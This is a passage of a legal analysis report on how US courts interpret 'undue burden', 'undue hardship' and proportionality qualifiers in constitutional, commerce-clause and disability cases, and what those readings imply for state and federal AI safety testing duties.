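# How courts read "undue burden" and proportionality tests, and what this predicts for AI safety rules

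## What burden and proportionality tests are, and where they can enter AI law

Many laws impose a duty and then limit it. A US employer must accommodate a disabled worker unless that would cause "undue hardship". A European authority may restrict a business only so far as the restriction is "proportionate" to its aim. Some of these limited duties have stayed strong for decades while others have come to require very little, and much of the difference has depended on how judges read two or three words. Legislators and officials now use the same words in AI proposals, so the older cases offer some guidance on what AI safety laws would achieve.

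In this report, a duty is what a law requires or forbids before any qualifier applies. A qualifier is wording that limits a duty, or a government's power to impose one, according to the burden the duty causes. A burden test is how a court decides whether the qualifier applies. It is a proportionality test if the court compares the burden with the aim or benefit of the measure.

Take a duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test each new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons. A legislature could write it in three ways:

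- A developer must run the tests before release.
- A developer must run the tests before release unless that would be unduly burdensome.
- A developer must carry out testing proportionate to the risk.

Suppose the tests take ten weeks and cost $15 million, and a developer releases a model without them. Under the absolute wording, the developer broke the law, and the time and money matter at most to the size of the penalty. Under "unduly burdensome", the trial is about whether ten weeks and $15 million are too much, and a developer that wins may owe no testing at all for that model. Under "proportionate", the developer always owes some testing, and the dispute is over how much. A weak model might justify a week of testing, and a very strong one might justify more than ten weeks. This wording can therefore demand more than the absolute one, although people tend to hear "proportionate" as a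 polite word for "lenient".

### Five questions

A court applying an "undue burden" or proportionality test has to answer five questions that the phrases themselves do little to answer. Judges decide any that the statute leaves open.

1. Whose burden counts? In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court reviewed a Pennsylvania abortion law under which a married woman had to notify her husband. The state's lawyers argued that the rule touched about one percent of women seeking abortions, since only 20 percent were married and 95 percent of those told their husbands anyway. The justices replied that the analysis begins with that one percent. A judge in an AI case would face the same choice between the typical developer and the smallest one the law covers.

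2. What is the burden compared with? It could be the company's resources, the benefit of the measure, or nothing at all, if the law simply sets a ceiling. Fifteen million dollars is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue and ruin for a start-up. It is cheap next to a pandemic and expensive next to a harmless model.

3. How large must it be? The threshold can be anything above trivial, or something substantial, or a cost far out of line with the risk.

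4. Who must prove it? This is the burden of proof, the obligation to convince the court, and it decides the case when the evidence is unclear. Pennsylvania also required a 24-hour wait before an abortion. The trial judge had found the wait "particularly burdensome" for poor women and those who lived far away, but had made no finding that it amounted to a substantial obstacle. The challengers in *Casey* lost on that point for want of the finding.

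5. Who decides? A judge may weigh the matter afresh, or may ask only whether a regulator's earlier decision was reasonable. Whoever decides first then has a large advantage.

### One phrase, several readings

The abortion cases show how much outcomes can change while the wording of a test stays the same. The controlling opinion in *Casey* defined an undue burden as a law whose purpose or effect is to put a "substantial obstacle" in the way of a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb. On that reading, the Court struck down Pennsylvania's husband-notice rule and upheld most of the rest of the law. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), a majority told judges to consider a law's benefits together with its burdens. Texas had required abortion doctors to hold admitting privileges at a hospital and clinics to meet the standards of surgical centres. The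 Court struck down both requirements because it saw no real health benefit to justify closed clinics and longer drives. Four years later, in *June Medical Services v. Russo*, it struck down a nearly identical Louisiana admitting-privileges law. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Invalidates Louisiana Admitting Privileges Law* (2020) explains that Chief Justice Roberts supplied the fifth vote solely out of respect for the 2016 precedent, and rejected the weighing of benefits. The four dissenters also opposed the 2016 reading, so a majority disagreed with it even though the challengers won. Justice Gorsuch's dissent called the benefits and burdens "incommensurable" and said that law school does not teach judges how to weigh them.

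In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled *Casey* and called its undue-burden test "unworkable". Justice Alito's majority opinion pointed out that Justice Stevens had applied the same test in *Casey* and reached the opposite result on the waiting period. Appeals courts had since split over parental notification, how much extra travel time was too much, and whether a law's benefits counted at all. This is strong evidence that the phrase gives judges little guidance, but weaker evidence about how it would work in AI law. *Dobbs* rested mainly on the holding that the Constitution confers no right to abortion, and workability was one of five reasons for abandoning the precedent. Judges also disagree about abortion more deeply than they are likely to disagree about laboratory testing. Finally, the Court was discarding a test that earlier justices had devised,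 and judges have less freedom to discard words that Congress has enacted, even if they find them hard to apply.

### Three places for a qualifier

In those cases the qualifier came from outside the law under challenge. The justices applied "undue burden" to Pennsylvania's rules as a constitutional limit. State AI laws face a similar limit in the dormant commerce clause, which US courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Under one of its tests, *Pike* balancing, courts can strike down even a law that treats local and outside firms alike. The challenger has to prove the case, and each suit reaches only one law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress to displace state AI laws, gives both as reasons why lawsuits alone will not stop states from regulating AI.

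A challenger who wins usually obtains an injunction, a court order that in these cases forbids officials to enforce the law. A judge can also grant a preliminary injunction before trial if the challenger looks likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Much of the power of these orders is that they can block a law before higher courts decide whether it is valid. In the litigation that became *Dobbs*, the trial judge permanently barred Mississippi from enforcing its 15-week limit on abortion, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court eventually upheld the law, but by then it had been blocked for years.

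Congress can also put a qualifier into a federal statute that displaces state laws. This displacement, called preemption, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where the federal text contains displacing words, from implied preemption, which judges infer when federal rules already fill the field, when nobody could comply with both laws, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. A clause displacing burdensome state AI laws would be express preemption. The White House's *National Policy Framework Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends such a clause for state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". A proposed moratorium on state AI laws contained similar words in June 2025. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026)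 recounts that the Senate struck the moratorium from a larger bill on 1 July 2025.

Such a clause would reach much further than a constitutional suit, because an appeals court's ruling on the meaning of "undue" would bear on every AI law in every state under that court. It is less clear who would have to prove the burden if Congress did not specify. Courts have at times presumed that a federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless Congress made that purpose plain. This presumption against preemption would help a state defend a safety law, but a 2016 Supreme Court decision suggested that it does not apply to clauses that expressly preempt state law. The Congressional Research Service reports that several appeals courts have followed that decision, while one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated.

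The last place a test can enter is inside the duty itself, as a defence. Pennsylvania's abortion law also had such a defence. It required doctors to give patients certain information, but excused a doctor who could show "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, that he or she reasonably believed the information would severely harm the patient. The doctor carried the burden of proof, and a successful defence excused only that doctor in that instance. This arrangement weakens a safety duty least. If the regulator loses a case, it loses only against that defendant, whereas a constitutional ruling can strike down a state's whole law and a preemption ruling can invalidate the laws of several states.

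### Rules, standards and laws too vague to stand

Legislators could often use numbers instead of words like "unduly burdensome". "Run these six tests on every model trained with more than a set amount of computing" is a rule, while "take reasonable care" and "unless unduly burdensome" are standards. Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards. The choice between them then depends largely on who should work out what the law should require. With a rule, officials do this once, in advance. With a standard, each company has to do it for itself, and a judge may have to do it again. Rules therefore suit conduct that many people repeat in much the same form, but they can fit individual cases badly. For example, a computing threshold covers a large harmless model and leaves out a small dangerous one.

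Standards may suit frontier AI because regulators would apply them to only a few developers, rather than to millions of people as with drivers, and because a fixed list of tests may be out of date within a year. But a developer knows what compliance would cost it, and the regulator mostly does not. If a standard depends on burden, the developer has a reason to overstate that cost, and the regulator has few ways to check it.

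A company might also argue that an open standard is itself unconstitutional. US courts hold a criminal law "void for vagueness" if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or is so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law on this ground. The law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for certain armed offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, and its definition of a violent felony included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The problem came from applying that phrase to an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime instead of to what the defendant had actually done. After nine years and four Supreme Court decisions, judges still disagreed about what they were supposed to measure.

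Justice Scalia's majority opinion in *Johnson* added that the Court did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. An undue-burden defence normally does this, since it concerns an actual company's costs. So a qualifier can be valid even if it is vague enough to make outcomes hard to predict. But applying a standard to real conduct does not always save a law. *Johnson* cites a 1921 decision in which the Court struck down a law that forbade grocers to charge an "unjust or unreasonable rate", even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have broken it. Nor is the vagueness doctrine confined to criminal trials, since the Court applied it to a deportation provision in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). A federal clause that displaced burdensome state laws would probably be even safer from a vagueness challenge than an undue-burden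 defence, because it would punish nobody, though companies would have to guess which state laws still bound them.

### How to tell that a duty has lost

A qualifier defeats the duty in practice when most attempts to apply the duty fail or nobody tries to apply it. Court losses are the easiest sign to count, but they are a rather poor measure because parties tend to settle the clear cases, leaving judges with a disproportionate number of close ones. A regulator that loses half its trials may still have nearly everyone else complying. The reason for a loss matters more than the number of losses. If the judge found the evidence weak, the regulator can bring better evidence next time. If the judge required a kind of proof that no regulator has the resources to assemble, the regulator may not be able to bring another case.

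Regulators who stop bringing cases are therefore a more worrying sign than regulators who lose them. But in court records, an agency that has given up looks the same as one that has no cases because everyone obeys. To tell them apart, it helps to know whether the agency stopped bringing cases after a particular ruling and whether companies changed what they do. A developer that settles by agreeing to run two of six tests has conceded something, but if officials accepted the deal because they feared a trial over "undue burden", the qualifier has removed most of the duty without any judge applying it.

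Long delay can have the same effect even when the government eventually wins. A chemical ban that takes effect five years late still protects people for as long as the chemical would otherwise have stayed in use. A duty to test AI models before release has a shorter useful life, because developers replace their leading models within months. If an injunction blocked that duty for two years, developers would release several generations of untested models before the state won its case.

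## Interstate commerce: from Pike v. Bruce Church to the pork case

Judges strike down state laws under the dormant commerce clause on two main grounds, discrimination and undue burden. If a law favours local businesses over outsiders, the state must prove that it had no neutral way to serve a legitimate purpose, which states almost never manage to do. A law that treats everyone alike can still be struck down if it unduly burdens interstate commerce. Challengers of safety laws mostly have to rely on this second ground, because legislators seldom write such laws to favour local firms.

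### The cantaloupe case

The modern wording of the undue-burden test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). The farming company Bruce Church grew cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, and trucked them 31 miles to its packing sheds in Blythe, California. Workers there sorted the melons and packed them in containers bearing the name of the California packer. In 1968 an Arizona official ordered the company to stop shipping loose melons out of the state, because Arizona law required growers to pack cantaloupes in approved closed containers. Bruce Church had no packing shed near Parker, and both sides agreed that one would take many months to build and cost about $200,000. Meanwhile the company stood to lose a crop worth $700,000.

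Arizona passed its packing law in 1929 to protect its growers' reputation from those among them who shipped inferior or deceptively packed fruit. Justice Stewart, writing for the Court, accepted this aim as legitimate. But Bruce Church's melons were unusually good, and the official only wanted buyers to know that they came from Arizona. Stewart called this interest "minimal at best" and held that it could not justify making a company build a plant it did not need.

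Stewart wrote that the nature of the burden mattered more than its cost, because the Court had long distrusted laws that force companies to do work inside a state when they could do it more efficiently elsewhere. Earlier decisions had treated such laws as almost automatically invalid. Pike, which gave the balancing test its name, was therefore a fairly easy case, in which Arizona had tried to pull work into the state for a weak reason. Stewart also pointed out that Arizona was not defending a safety law, and that courts had long accepted local regulation of safety.

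### How a judge applies the test

A judge applying *Pike* first checks that the law is even-handed and affects interstate commerce only incidentally. A law that fails this check faces the much stricter review applied to discriminatory laws. The judge then asks whether the law serves a legitimate local aim, and the answer is rarely disputed.

*Bibb Balancing* (2023), by the law professors Knoll and Mason, distinguishes the size of the burden on interstate commerce from the cost to the company. Minimum-wage laws and building codes can be expensive, but they cost locals and outsiders the same, so they do not discourage trade across state lines any more than trade within the state. On this view, such costs do not make a law invalid under the dormant commerce clause, however high they are, as long as the state has some legitimate reason for the law.

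Finally, the judge compares the two sides. The state wins unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The test allows less burden if the state could have achieved as much with less effect on interstate trade. But Knoll and Mason note that the Supreme Court sometimes skips this question, and left it out when it restated the test in 2018.

Most of this favours the state. The word "clearly" means that the state wins close cases, and the challenger has to supply the proof. But the wording leaves open how far judges should trust a legislature's own view of the benefits, for example, when a state says that its law saves lives and a company's experts say that it does not.

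### Two safety laws that fell

Illinois lost such an argument in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), where the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned much as it did in the cantaloupe case eleven years later. The state had required trucks to carry curved mudguards, although straight ones were legal in at least 45 states. Illinois argued that curved guards stopped debris from flying into the windscreens of following vehicles. The trial court found that they had no advantage over straight ones and created new dangers, because they trapped heat around the brakes and could fall off onto the road.

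The guards cost $30 or more per vehicle, and fitting them to every truck would have cost each company that sued between $4,500 and $45,840. Justice Douglas wrote that the Court would have upheld the law if cost had been the only problem, even with the dispute over safety. The Court struck it down because it conflicted with other states' rules. Arkansas required straight flaps, so a trailer could not comply with both states' laws at once. Changing the guards took two to four hours and involved welding, which would have been very dangerous on a trailer loaded with explosives.

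The Illinois law also disrupted "interlining", in which one carrier hands a loaded trailer to another for part of the journey. Interline traffic made up over 60 percent of the business of five of the six companies, and an Illinois carrier could not make a distant partner change its mudguards. Yet none of the six did more than 7 percent of its driving in Illinois. Douglas called this one of the few cases in which an even-handed safety law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. He added that a new safety device might be so compelling that other states would have to give way, but that Illinois had not come close to showing that its mudguard was such a device.

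The evidence weighed even more heavily against the state in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp.* (1981). Iowa banned 65-foot double-trailer trucks, known as doubles, while every other state in the West and Midwest allowed them. Consolidated, one of the country's largest carriers, had to send its doubles around Iowa, take them apart at the border or use smaller trucks. The ban cost trucking companies about $12.6 million a year, including about $2 million for Consolidated.

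Iowa said that doubles were more dangerous than ordinary 55-foot trucks. During a 14-day trial, the company produced its accident records for 1978, when each kind of truck had covered 56 million miles on identical routes:

| | 55-foot single trailers | 65-foot doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 106 |
| Injuries | 27 | 17 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |

Iowa's own statistician admitted that this was "moderately strong evidence" of a higher injury rate for the shorter trucks. The state's transportation department had earlier told the legislature that experience elsewhere did not show that doubles were less safe, and no witness for Iowa testified that they were more dangerous overall. Iowa's director of transportation conceded that the ban caused additional accidents, mostly in other states, because trucks were driving further to avoid Iowa.

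Iowa had also written exceptions that helped its own people. Border cities could adopt the neighbouring state's longer limit, and trucks carrying livestock could be 60 feet long. The legislature had once passed a bill to allow doubles, but the governor vetoed it, saying it would mostly benefit out-of-state trucking firms. Justice Powell concluded that the safety interest was "illusory" and that, because of the exceptions, the law no longer deserved the trust judges normally place in a state's safety rules.

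Powell spoke for only four of the nine justices, however. Justices Brennan and Marshall agreed that the ban was invalid but considered the trial evidence on safety irrelevant. They thought a law's validity should depend on what legislators knew and were trying to do, not on how well the state's lawyers performed years later. They voted against Iowa because its real purpose was to push traffic onto its neighbours. Brennan added that once a safety benefit is more than illusory or insubstantial, judges must let legislators weigh it against the burden on interstate commerce.

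Three more justices would have upheld the ban. Justice Rehnquist's dissent in *Kassel* pointed out that some 17 states also barred these trucks, so Iowa was less of an outlier than Powell made it seem. As Knoll and Mason describe the dissent, judges should ask only whether a rational law was a pretext for discrimination. Five justices therefore refused to let a trial judge's view of the evidence overturn a law that was genuinely meant to improve safety and had some benefit. This makes *Kassel* a weaker precedent against safety rules than its result suggests.

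### A ban on plastic milk jugs

The U.S. Supreme Court heard another burden case, *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co.* (1981), the day before *Kassel*, and in that one the state won. Minnesota had banned the sale of milk in plastic containers that customers could neither return nor refill, but it still allowed cardboard cartons. Its legislators said the ban would save energy and reduce waste. Opponents said shoppers would switch to cardboard, which they thought was worse for the environment.

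The trial judge found the evidence "in sharp conflict", resolved it against the state and struck down the ban. He also found that the ban's real purpose was to help local dairies and the pulpwood industry, which supplied the material for cartons. The state's highest court accepted that the purpose was environmental but concluded that the ban would not achieve it. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brennan wrote that states do not have to convince judges that their laws are wise, and that challengers have to show that legislators could not reasonably have believed the facts behind the law. The Minnesota legislature had seen a reputable study indicating that plastic jugs took up more space in landfills, and that was enough to uphold the ban, even though Brennan called the challengers' evidence "impressive".

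Brennan wrote those passages about equal protection, the constitutional rule against irrational distinctions. The Supreme Court considered the commerce clause separately and found the burden slight. Milk could still cross the Minnesota border freely, and most dairies already used more than one kind of package. Out-of-state businesses suffered more because the plastics industry was mostly outside Minnesota, while the pulpwood industry was partly inside it. But the Court did not find this burden "clearly excessive" compared with the state's interest in conservation. Justice Powell wanted the lower courts to reconsider whether the legislature had been protecting local industry.

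Trial judges disbelieved both Minnesota and Iowa. The Supreme Court still upheld Minnesota's law, which had a respectable study behind it and cost interstate traders little, but struck down Iowa's, which had no study behind it and cost truckers millions of dollars. A state apparently does not need to win the scientific argument, but it needs some evidence of its own, particularly when its law heavily burdens interstate commerce.

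### Burdens from one state's law and burdens from differing laws

Knoll and Mason argue that judges use the name *Pike* for two different inquiries. In the cantaloupe case, Arizona's law was a burden whatever other states did. Even if every state had copied it, growers working in several states would have needed a packing plant in each. Knoll and Mason call this a single-state burden and compare it to a toll at the border. The mudguard law was a burden only because other states had different rules. If every state had required curved guards, nobody would have had to stop at the Illinois line to change them. They call this a mismatch burden.

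The same check works on an AI safety law. Suppose one state required ten weeks of testing before the release of a powerful model, and no other state required any. That would be a mismatch burden, because it would disappear if every other state adopted the same tests. If the state also required developers to run the tests in a laboratory within its borders, it would add a single-state burden like Arizona's, which would grow if other states copied the requirement.

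The distinction matters because judges need a baseline for assessing a mismatched law. In *Bibb* the justices treated other states' straight flaps as normal and Illinois as the sole cause of the conflict, although the welding at the border resulted from the laws of at least two states. They also used that baseline to measure the safety benefit, asking how much better curved guards were than straight ones. This puts a state that regulates first at a disadvantage. It has to justify the whole difference between its rule and everyone else's, and if it loses, it must in practice adopt the majority's rule. Knoll and Mason also think such decisions are more likely to produce deregulation than decisions in single-state cases.

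The Supreme Court has never settled whether judges should intervene when a state law isn't protectionist but merely differs from other states' laws. In 1938 it upheld South Carolina's limits on the width and weight of trucks, even though most interstate trucks exceeded them. In 1945 it struck down Arizona's limit on the length of trains. In 1978 it upheld an Iowa tax formula that no other state used, because choosing a national formula was a job for Congress. Of the eight mismatch cases that Knoll and Mason work through, the states lost four and won three, and the justices sent one back for more evidence. Knoll and Mason picked those cases to illustrate a distinction, so the counts don't show how often states win in general. They admit that the distinction does not explain the different results "in a satisfying way".

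### The pork case

The Court returned to the subject in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018, forbids the sale in the state of whole pork from pigs, or the offspring of pigs, kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. The law applies wherever the farm is, and California imports most of its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost of compliance. Two farming groups sued. The trial judge dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the justices had to decide only whether the complaint, if true, described a violation of the Constitution.

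The producers mainly argued for a near-automatic rule against state laws that in practice control business in other states, an argument that did not depend on balancing. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) reports that all nine justices rejected this rule. Justice Gorsuch wrote that many ordinary state laws affect conduct elsewhere, and that the older decisions the producers cited involved deliberate discrimination against outsiders.

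The producers also argued, as a fallback, that Proposition 12 failed *Pike* balancing, and the justices split on this argument. To get a trial, they needed five justices who thought both that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce and that a court could weigh that burden against California's reasons for the law.

| Justices | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? | Vote |
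|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for weighing |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |

Five justices saw a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh that burden against the law's benefits. But only four agreed with the pork producers on both points, so the producers lost five to four.

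Gorsuch found no substantial burden because producers had choices. They could change how they kept all their pigs, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Some would lose business to competitors who adapted, but he did not consider a shift in market share between producers a burden on commerce itself. Kavanaugh replied that California's market is so large that producers had little real choice. The two disagreed about whose burden counts. Gorsuch looked at the flow of goods as a whole, so under his approach a law can badly hurt a company without burdening interstate commerce.

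Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that a judge has no way to weigh money against moral objections to cruelty. They called the two "incommensurable" and said that such choices belong to elected officials. Justice Scalia had made the same complaint in 1988, when he compared balancing to "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

Roberts, writing for four of the six justices who kept the test, conceded that judges could misuse it as a "freewheeling" comparison of benefits and burdens. But he thought it protected free private trade across a national market, which he considered basic to the Constitution, and he rejected the idea that it applies only to discriminatory laws. The other two, Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed that the Court's precedents allow at least some challenges to laws that do not discriminate.

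The Congressional Research Service concludes that future challengers will need to allege discrimination before a court will weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with those six votes. It rests on a passage that a majority did join, in which Gorsuch tied *Pike* to the Court's discrimination cases and put the producers' claim "well outside" the "heartland" of the test. Lower-court judges who want to dismiss a burden claim can quote that passage and the majority's call for "extreme caution" before striking down democratically adopted laws, while judges who want to hear one can cite the six votes.

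### Whether a burden can be measured

Gorsuch doubted that judges could compare burdens with benefits. Jordan (2025), in *What on Earth Is a Burden on Interstate Commerce?*, goes further, arguing that judges may be unable even to identify a burden without taking sides, because states disagree about what counts as a burden or a benefit and how much each should weigh. If pork from closely confined pigs disappears from California shops, a farmer in another state sees lost trade, while a Californian who voted for Proposition 12 sees the law working. The Constitution offers no obvious principle for choosing between these views. Some scholars have proposed economic cost–benefit analysis as a neutral measure, but Jordan answers that it too rests on a controversial view of what matters, and that judges should hesitate to write it into the Constitution.

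Jordan would therefore abandon *Pike*, but might keep something like it for things whose purpose nobody disputes, such as trucks and trains. A truck is for moving goods safely and quickly, so everyone would agree that a rule that slows it without making it safer is a burden. This reasoning fits the mudguard and truck-length cases well.

The objection is weaker when either the burden or the benefit is negligible. Powell did not need a precise measure in *Kassel*, because he had found almost no safety benefit to set against a cost of $12.6 million a year. The same was true in *Pike*. But when a law has both a large burden and real benefits, the lack of a neutral measure leaves judges with little but their own preferences. The "clearly excessive" standard should usually save such a law, because a judge who cannot tell whether the burden outweighs the benefits can hardly find it clearly excessive.

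### Lower courts since the pork case

One of the states' most notable lower-court defeats since 2023 rested on extraterritoriality, the principle that a state may not regulate business that takes place wholly outside its borders, rather than on balancing. Minnesota had forbidden drug manufacturers to impose "excessive" price increases on generic medicines that reach consumers in the state, and a trade association of manufacturers sued. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against the law. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes the ruling as one of the first major appeals-court decisions on extraterritoriality since the pork case.

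Neither the association's manufacturers nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The manufacturers sell in bulk to wholesalers under nationwide contracts and do not control where the medicines end up. Minnesota conceded that a Colorado manufacturer could owe a penalty for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit concluded that the law therefore controlled prices in other states. The Supreme Court had struck down such price controls in earlier cases, which the pork decision did not overrule. The judges rejected Minnesota's argument that the pork decision had created a practical presumption in favour of laws that do not discriminate.

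The ruling is poor evidence about *Pike* because the judges did not decide whether the law was valid by weighing its burdens against its benefits. But they listed a burden that outweighs a law's benefits as a separate ground for striking a law down, so they evidently thought the balancing test still applied after the 2023 pork case.

The trial judge had granted the injunction on 4 December 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the appeals court issued a two-sentence order refusing to reconsider its ruling. The two sides then reached an agreement, and the trial court entered final judgment on the commerce-clause dispute that November, when the injunction had been in place for almost two years (*Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025).

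Other judges have reached different results on similar laws. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that an appeals court struck down a Maryland price-gouging law in 2018 for regulating sales wholly outside the state, while a federal judge in Illinois refused in 2025 to block that state's version, finding that it probably did not have this defect. A state can reduce the risk of losing by how it drafts a duty. California won with a law that regulated pork sold in California, even though the farms were elsewhere, while Minnesota lost with one that attached its penalty to the price in a sale between two parties outside the state. Companies suing over state AI laws will probably argue that their case is closer to Minnesota's.

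### How much the test restrains states today

*Pike* balancing now does fairly little to restrain states, at least in the Supreme Court. Greve compiled a data set of the Court's dormant commerce clause decisions from the New Deal era onwards and finds that it tends to support the common scholarly view that the justices have substantially relaxed the limits on states. The main exceptions are disputes over alcohol and over remote sales of goods across state lines, where the Court has stayed more protective of interstate trade. The data set also covers discrimination cases, so it cannot give a success rate for balancing alone.

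States have lost even less often in the Supreme Court under the balancing test. Knoll and Mason cite a leading treatise for the claim that the Court had not struck down a state law under *Pike* for "a generation", and that the last example was a 1982 decision on corporate takeovers. The exact date depends on which cases one counts, since Knoll and Mason also discuss decisions from 1988 and 1994 as examples of balancing. On any of these dates, the Court had gone decades without striking down a law this way when it heard the pork case. But the same treatise describes balancing as "alive and well in the lower courts", which sometimes strike down laws under it, and a company that wants to delay a law needs to persuade only one trial judge.

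On this evidence, the qualifier does not defeat most state-imposed duties. The laws most at risk are those that, like the Illinois and Iowa laws, conflict with other states' rules or make companies reorganise a national operation, with hardly any evidence of benefit. Even then, the justices have sometimes left the problem to Congress, which can impose a national rule at any time.

The pork decision may nonetheless protect a safety law less than it protected Proposition 12. Barrett accepted that the producers had alleged a substantial burden, and voted against them only because she thought no court could weigh that burden against a moral interest in how animals live. Injuries prevented and money spent are easier to compare. If she thought a court could weigh them, a similar complaint against a safety law might have won five votes for a trial. The challenger would still have to prove at trial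 that the burden was clearly excessive. Consolidated could prove this because it had accident records covering 56 million miles for each kind of truck. A developer challenging a duty to test AI models for rare catastrophes would have no comparable record to show that the tests prevent nothing.

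## Disability accommodation: "undue hardship" and "undue burden"

A company that challenges a state law under the commerce clause has to prove that the burden is excessive, and it usually fails. In US disability law, the party that owes the duty must supply the proof. Employers and public agencies must accommodate disabled people unless they show that doing so would cause "undue hardship" or an "undue burden". They have seldom succeeded on grounds of cost. Disabled workers still lost most of their reported cases in the 1990s, largely because of other wording in the same law.

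### "Significant difficulty or expense"

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires employers to make "reasonable accommodation" for disabled workers who can do the job. This might be a different desk, a later shift or a sign-language interpreter. The employer need not provide it if it can "demonstrate" undue hardship, which the act defines as "an action requiring significant difficulty or expense".

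Congress listed factors for judges to consider: the nature and cost of the accommodation, the finances and staff numbers of the workplace, the finances and size of the whole organisation, and the type of business, including the workplace's ties to its parent company. A small branch of a national chain therefore cannot rely on its own accounts alone. According to the ADA National Network's *What is considered an "undue hardship" for a reasonable accommodation?*, the chain's overall resources also count, as does its financial and administrative relationship to the branch.

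These factors largely determine whose burden counts and what a judge should compare it with. An interpreter who costs $20,000 a year may be a significant expense for a firm of 20 people, but hardly for a bank. Firms with fewer than 15 workers don't have to prove undue hardship, because the act's employment rules don't apply to them.

The House of Representatives rejected an amendment that would have presumed undue hardship whenever an accommodation cost more than 10 percent of the worker's salary. Employers would have found that rule much easier to apply, but it would have protected the lowest-paid workers least and applied the same limit to a corner shop and an oil company.

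An employer also needs specific evidence to prove undue hardship. Under guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these rules, "generalized conclusions" are not enough. The passage, reprinted in Corada's *Undue Hardship Issues*, calls for an individual assessment of a particular accommodation under current circumstances. The Ninth Circuit's *12.10 ADA—Defenses—Undue Hardship*, a model jury instruction for the western states, directs jurors to consider the net cost after tax credits and outside funding.

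The definition leaves open whether an employer can count accommodations it has already granted when it claims that another would be an undue hardship. The law professor Nicole Porter begins *Cumulative Hardship* (2018) with an employer who could easily afford one worker's request but has already granted similar requests to several others. Much the same question would arise if a developer already had to run safety tests for several states and another state added its own.

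### How the defence began

The defence is older than the ADA. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in programmes that federal agencies run or fund. Its text has no exception for burdensome accommodations, so the Supreme Court worked out the limits itself.

In *Southeastern Community College v. Davis* (1979), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with a nursing college that had rejected Frances Davis, a practical nurse with a severe hearing disability who wanted to train as a registered nurse. She would have needed close personal supervision with patients and would probably have had to skip the clinical courses, and the Court held that section 504 did not require the college to change its programme so fundamentally. It added that refusing to adapt could sometimes be discrimination, for example where new technology let disabled people take part without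 "undue financial and administrative burdens". Judges and regulators later turned that phrase into a defence.

In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), Tennessee wanted to save money on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, by paying for 14 days in hospital a year instead of 20. Among hospital patients, 27.4 percent of disabled people had stayed longer than 14 days, compared with 7.8 percent of others. The Court held that section 504 guarantees "meaningful access" to a benefit, and that disabled patients would still have it because they would get the same 14 days as everyone else. The justices said they wanted to keep the law "within manageable bounds".

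Tennessee won because its duty did not extend to six more days, so it did not have to prove that providing them would be an undue burden. Employers later won many ADA cases in a similar way.

### Who has to prove what

The ADA requires the employer to prove undue hardship. It also requires an accommodation to be "reasonable", but doesn't specify who must prove that. If the worker must prove it, and if a reasonable accommodation is one that is worth its cost, the worker bears much of the burden of proof that the hardship defence was supposed to place on the employer.

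The best-known decision along these lines is the Seventh Circuit's *Vande Zande v. State of Wisconsin Department of Administration* (1995). Lori Vande Zande, a state employee who used a wheelchair, asked for a lower kitchenette sink on her floor because the existing one was too high for her. The National Association of Realtors' *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin Dep't of Administration* gives the cost as $150 for her floor or $2,000 for the whole building. The state refused, and she had to use a nearby bathroom sink.

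Wisconsin won even though $2,000 was not a significant expense for the state. Judge Posner reasoned that the law does not require an employer to spend even a modest sum to give disabled workers identical conditions if an equivalent sink is nearby. In his view, a worker must show that an accommodation would be effective and that its cost is not out of proportion to its benefit. The employer can then try to prove that the cost is excessive in relation to the benefit or to its own finances. Posner worried that if judges looked only at a rich defendant's resources, a state, which can raise taxes, might have to spend enormous sums on trivial improvements.

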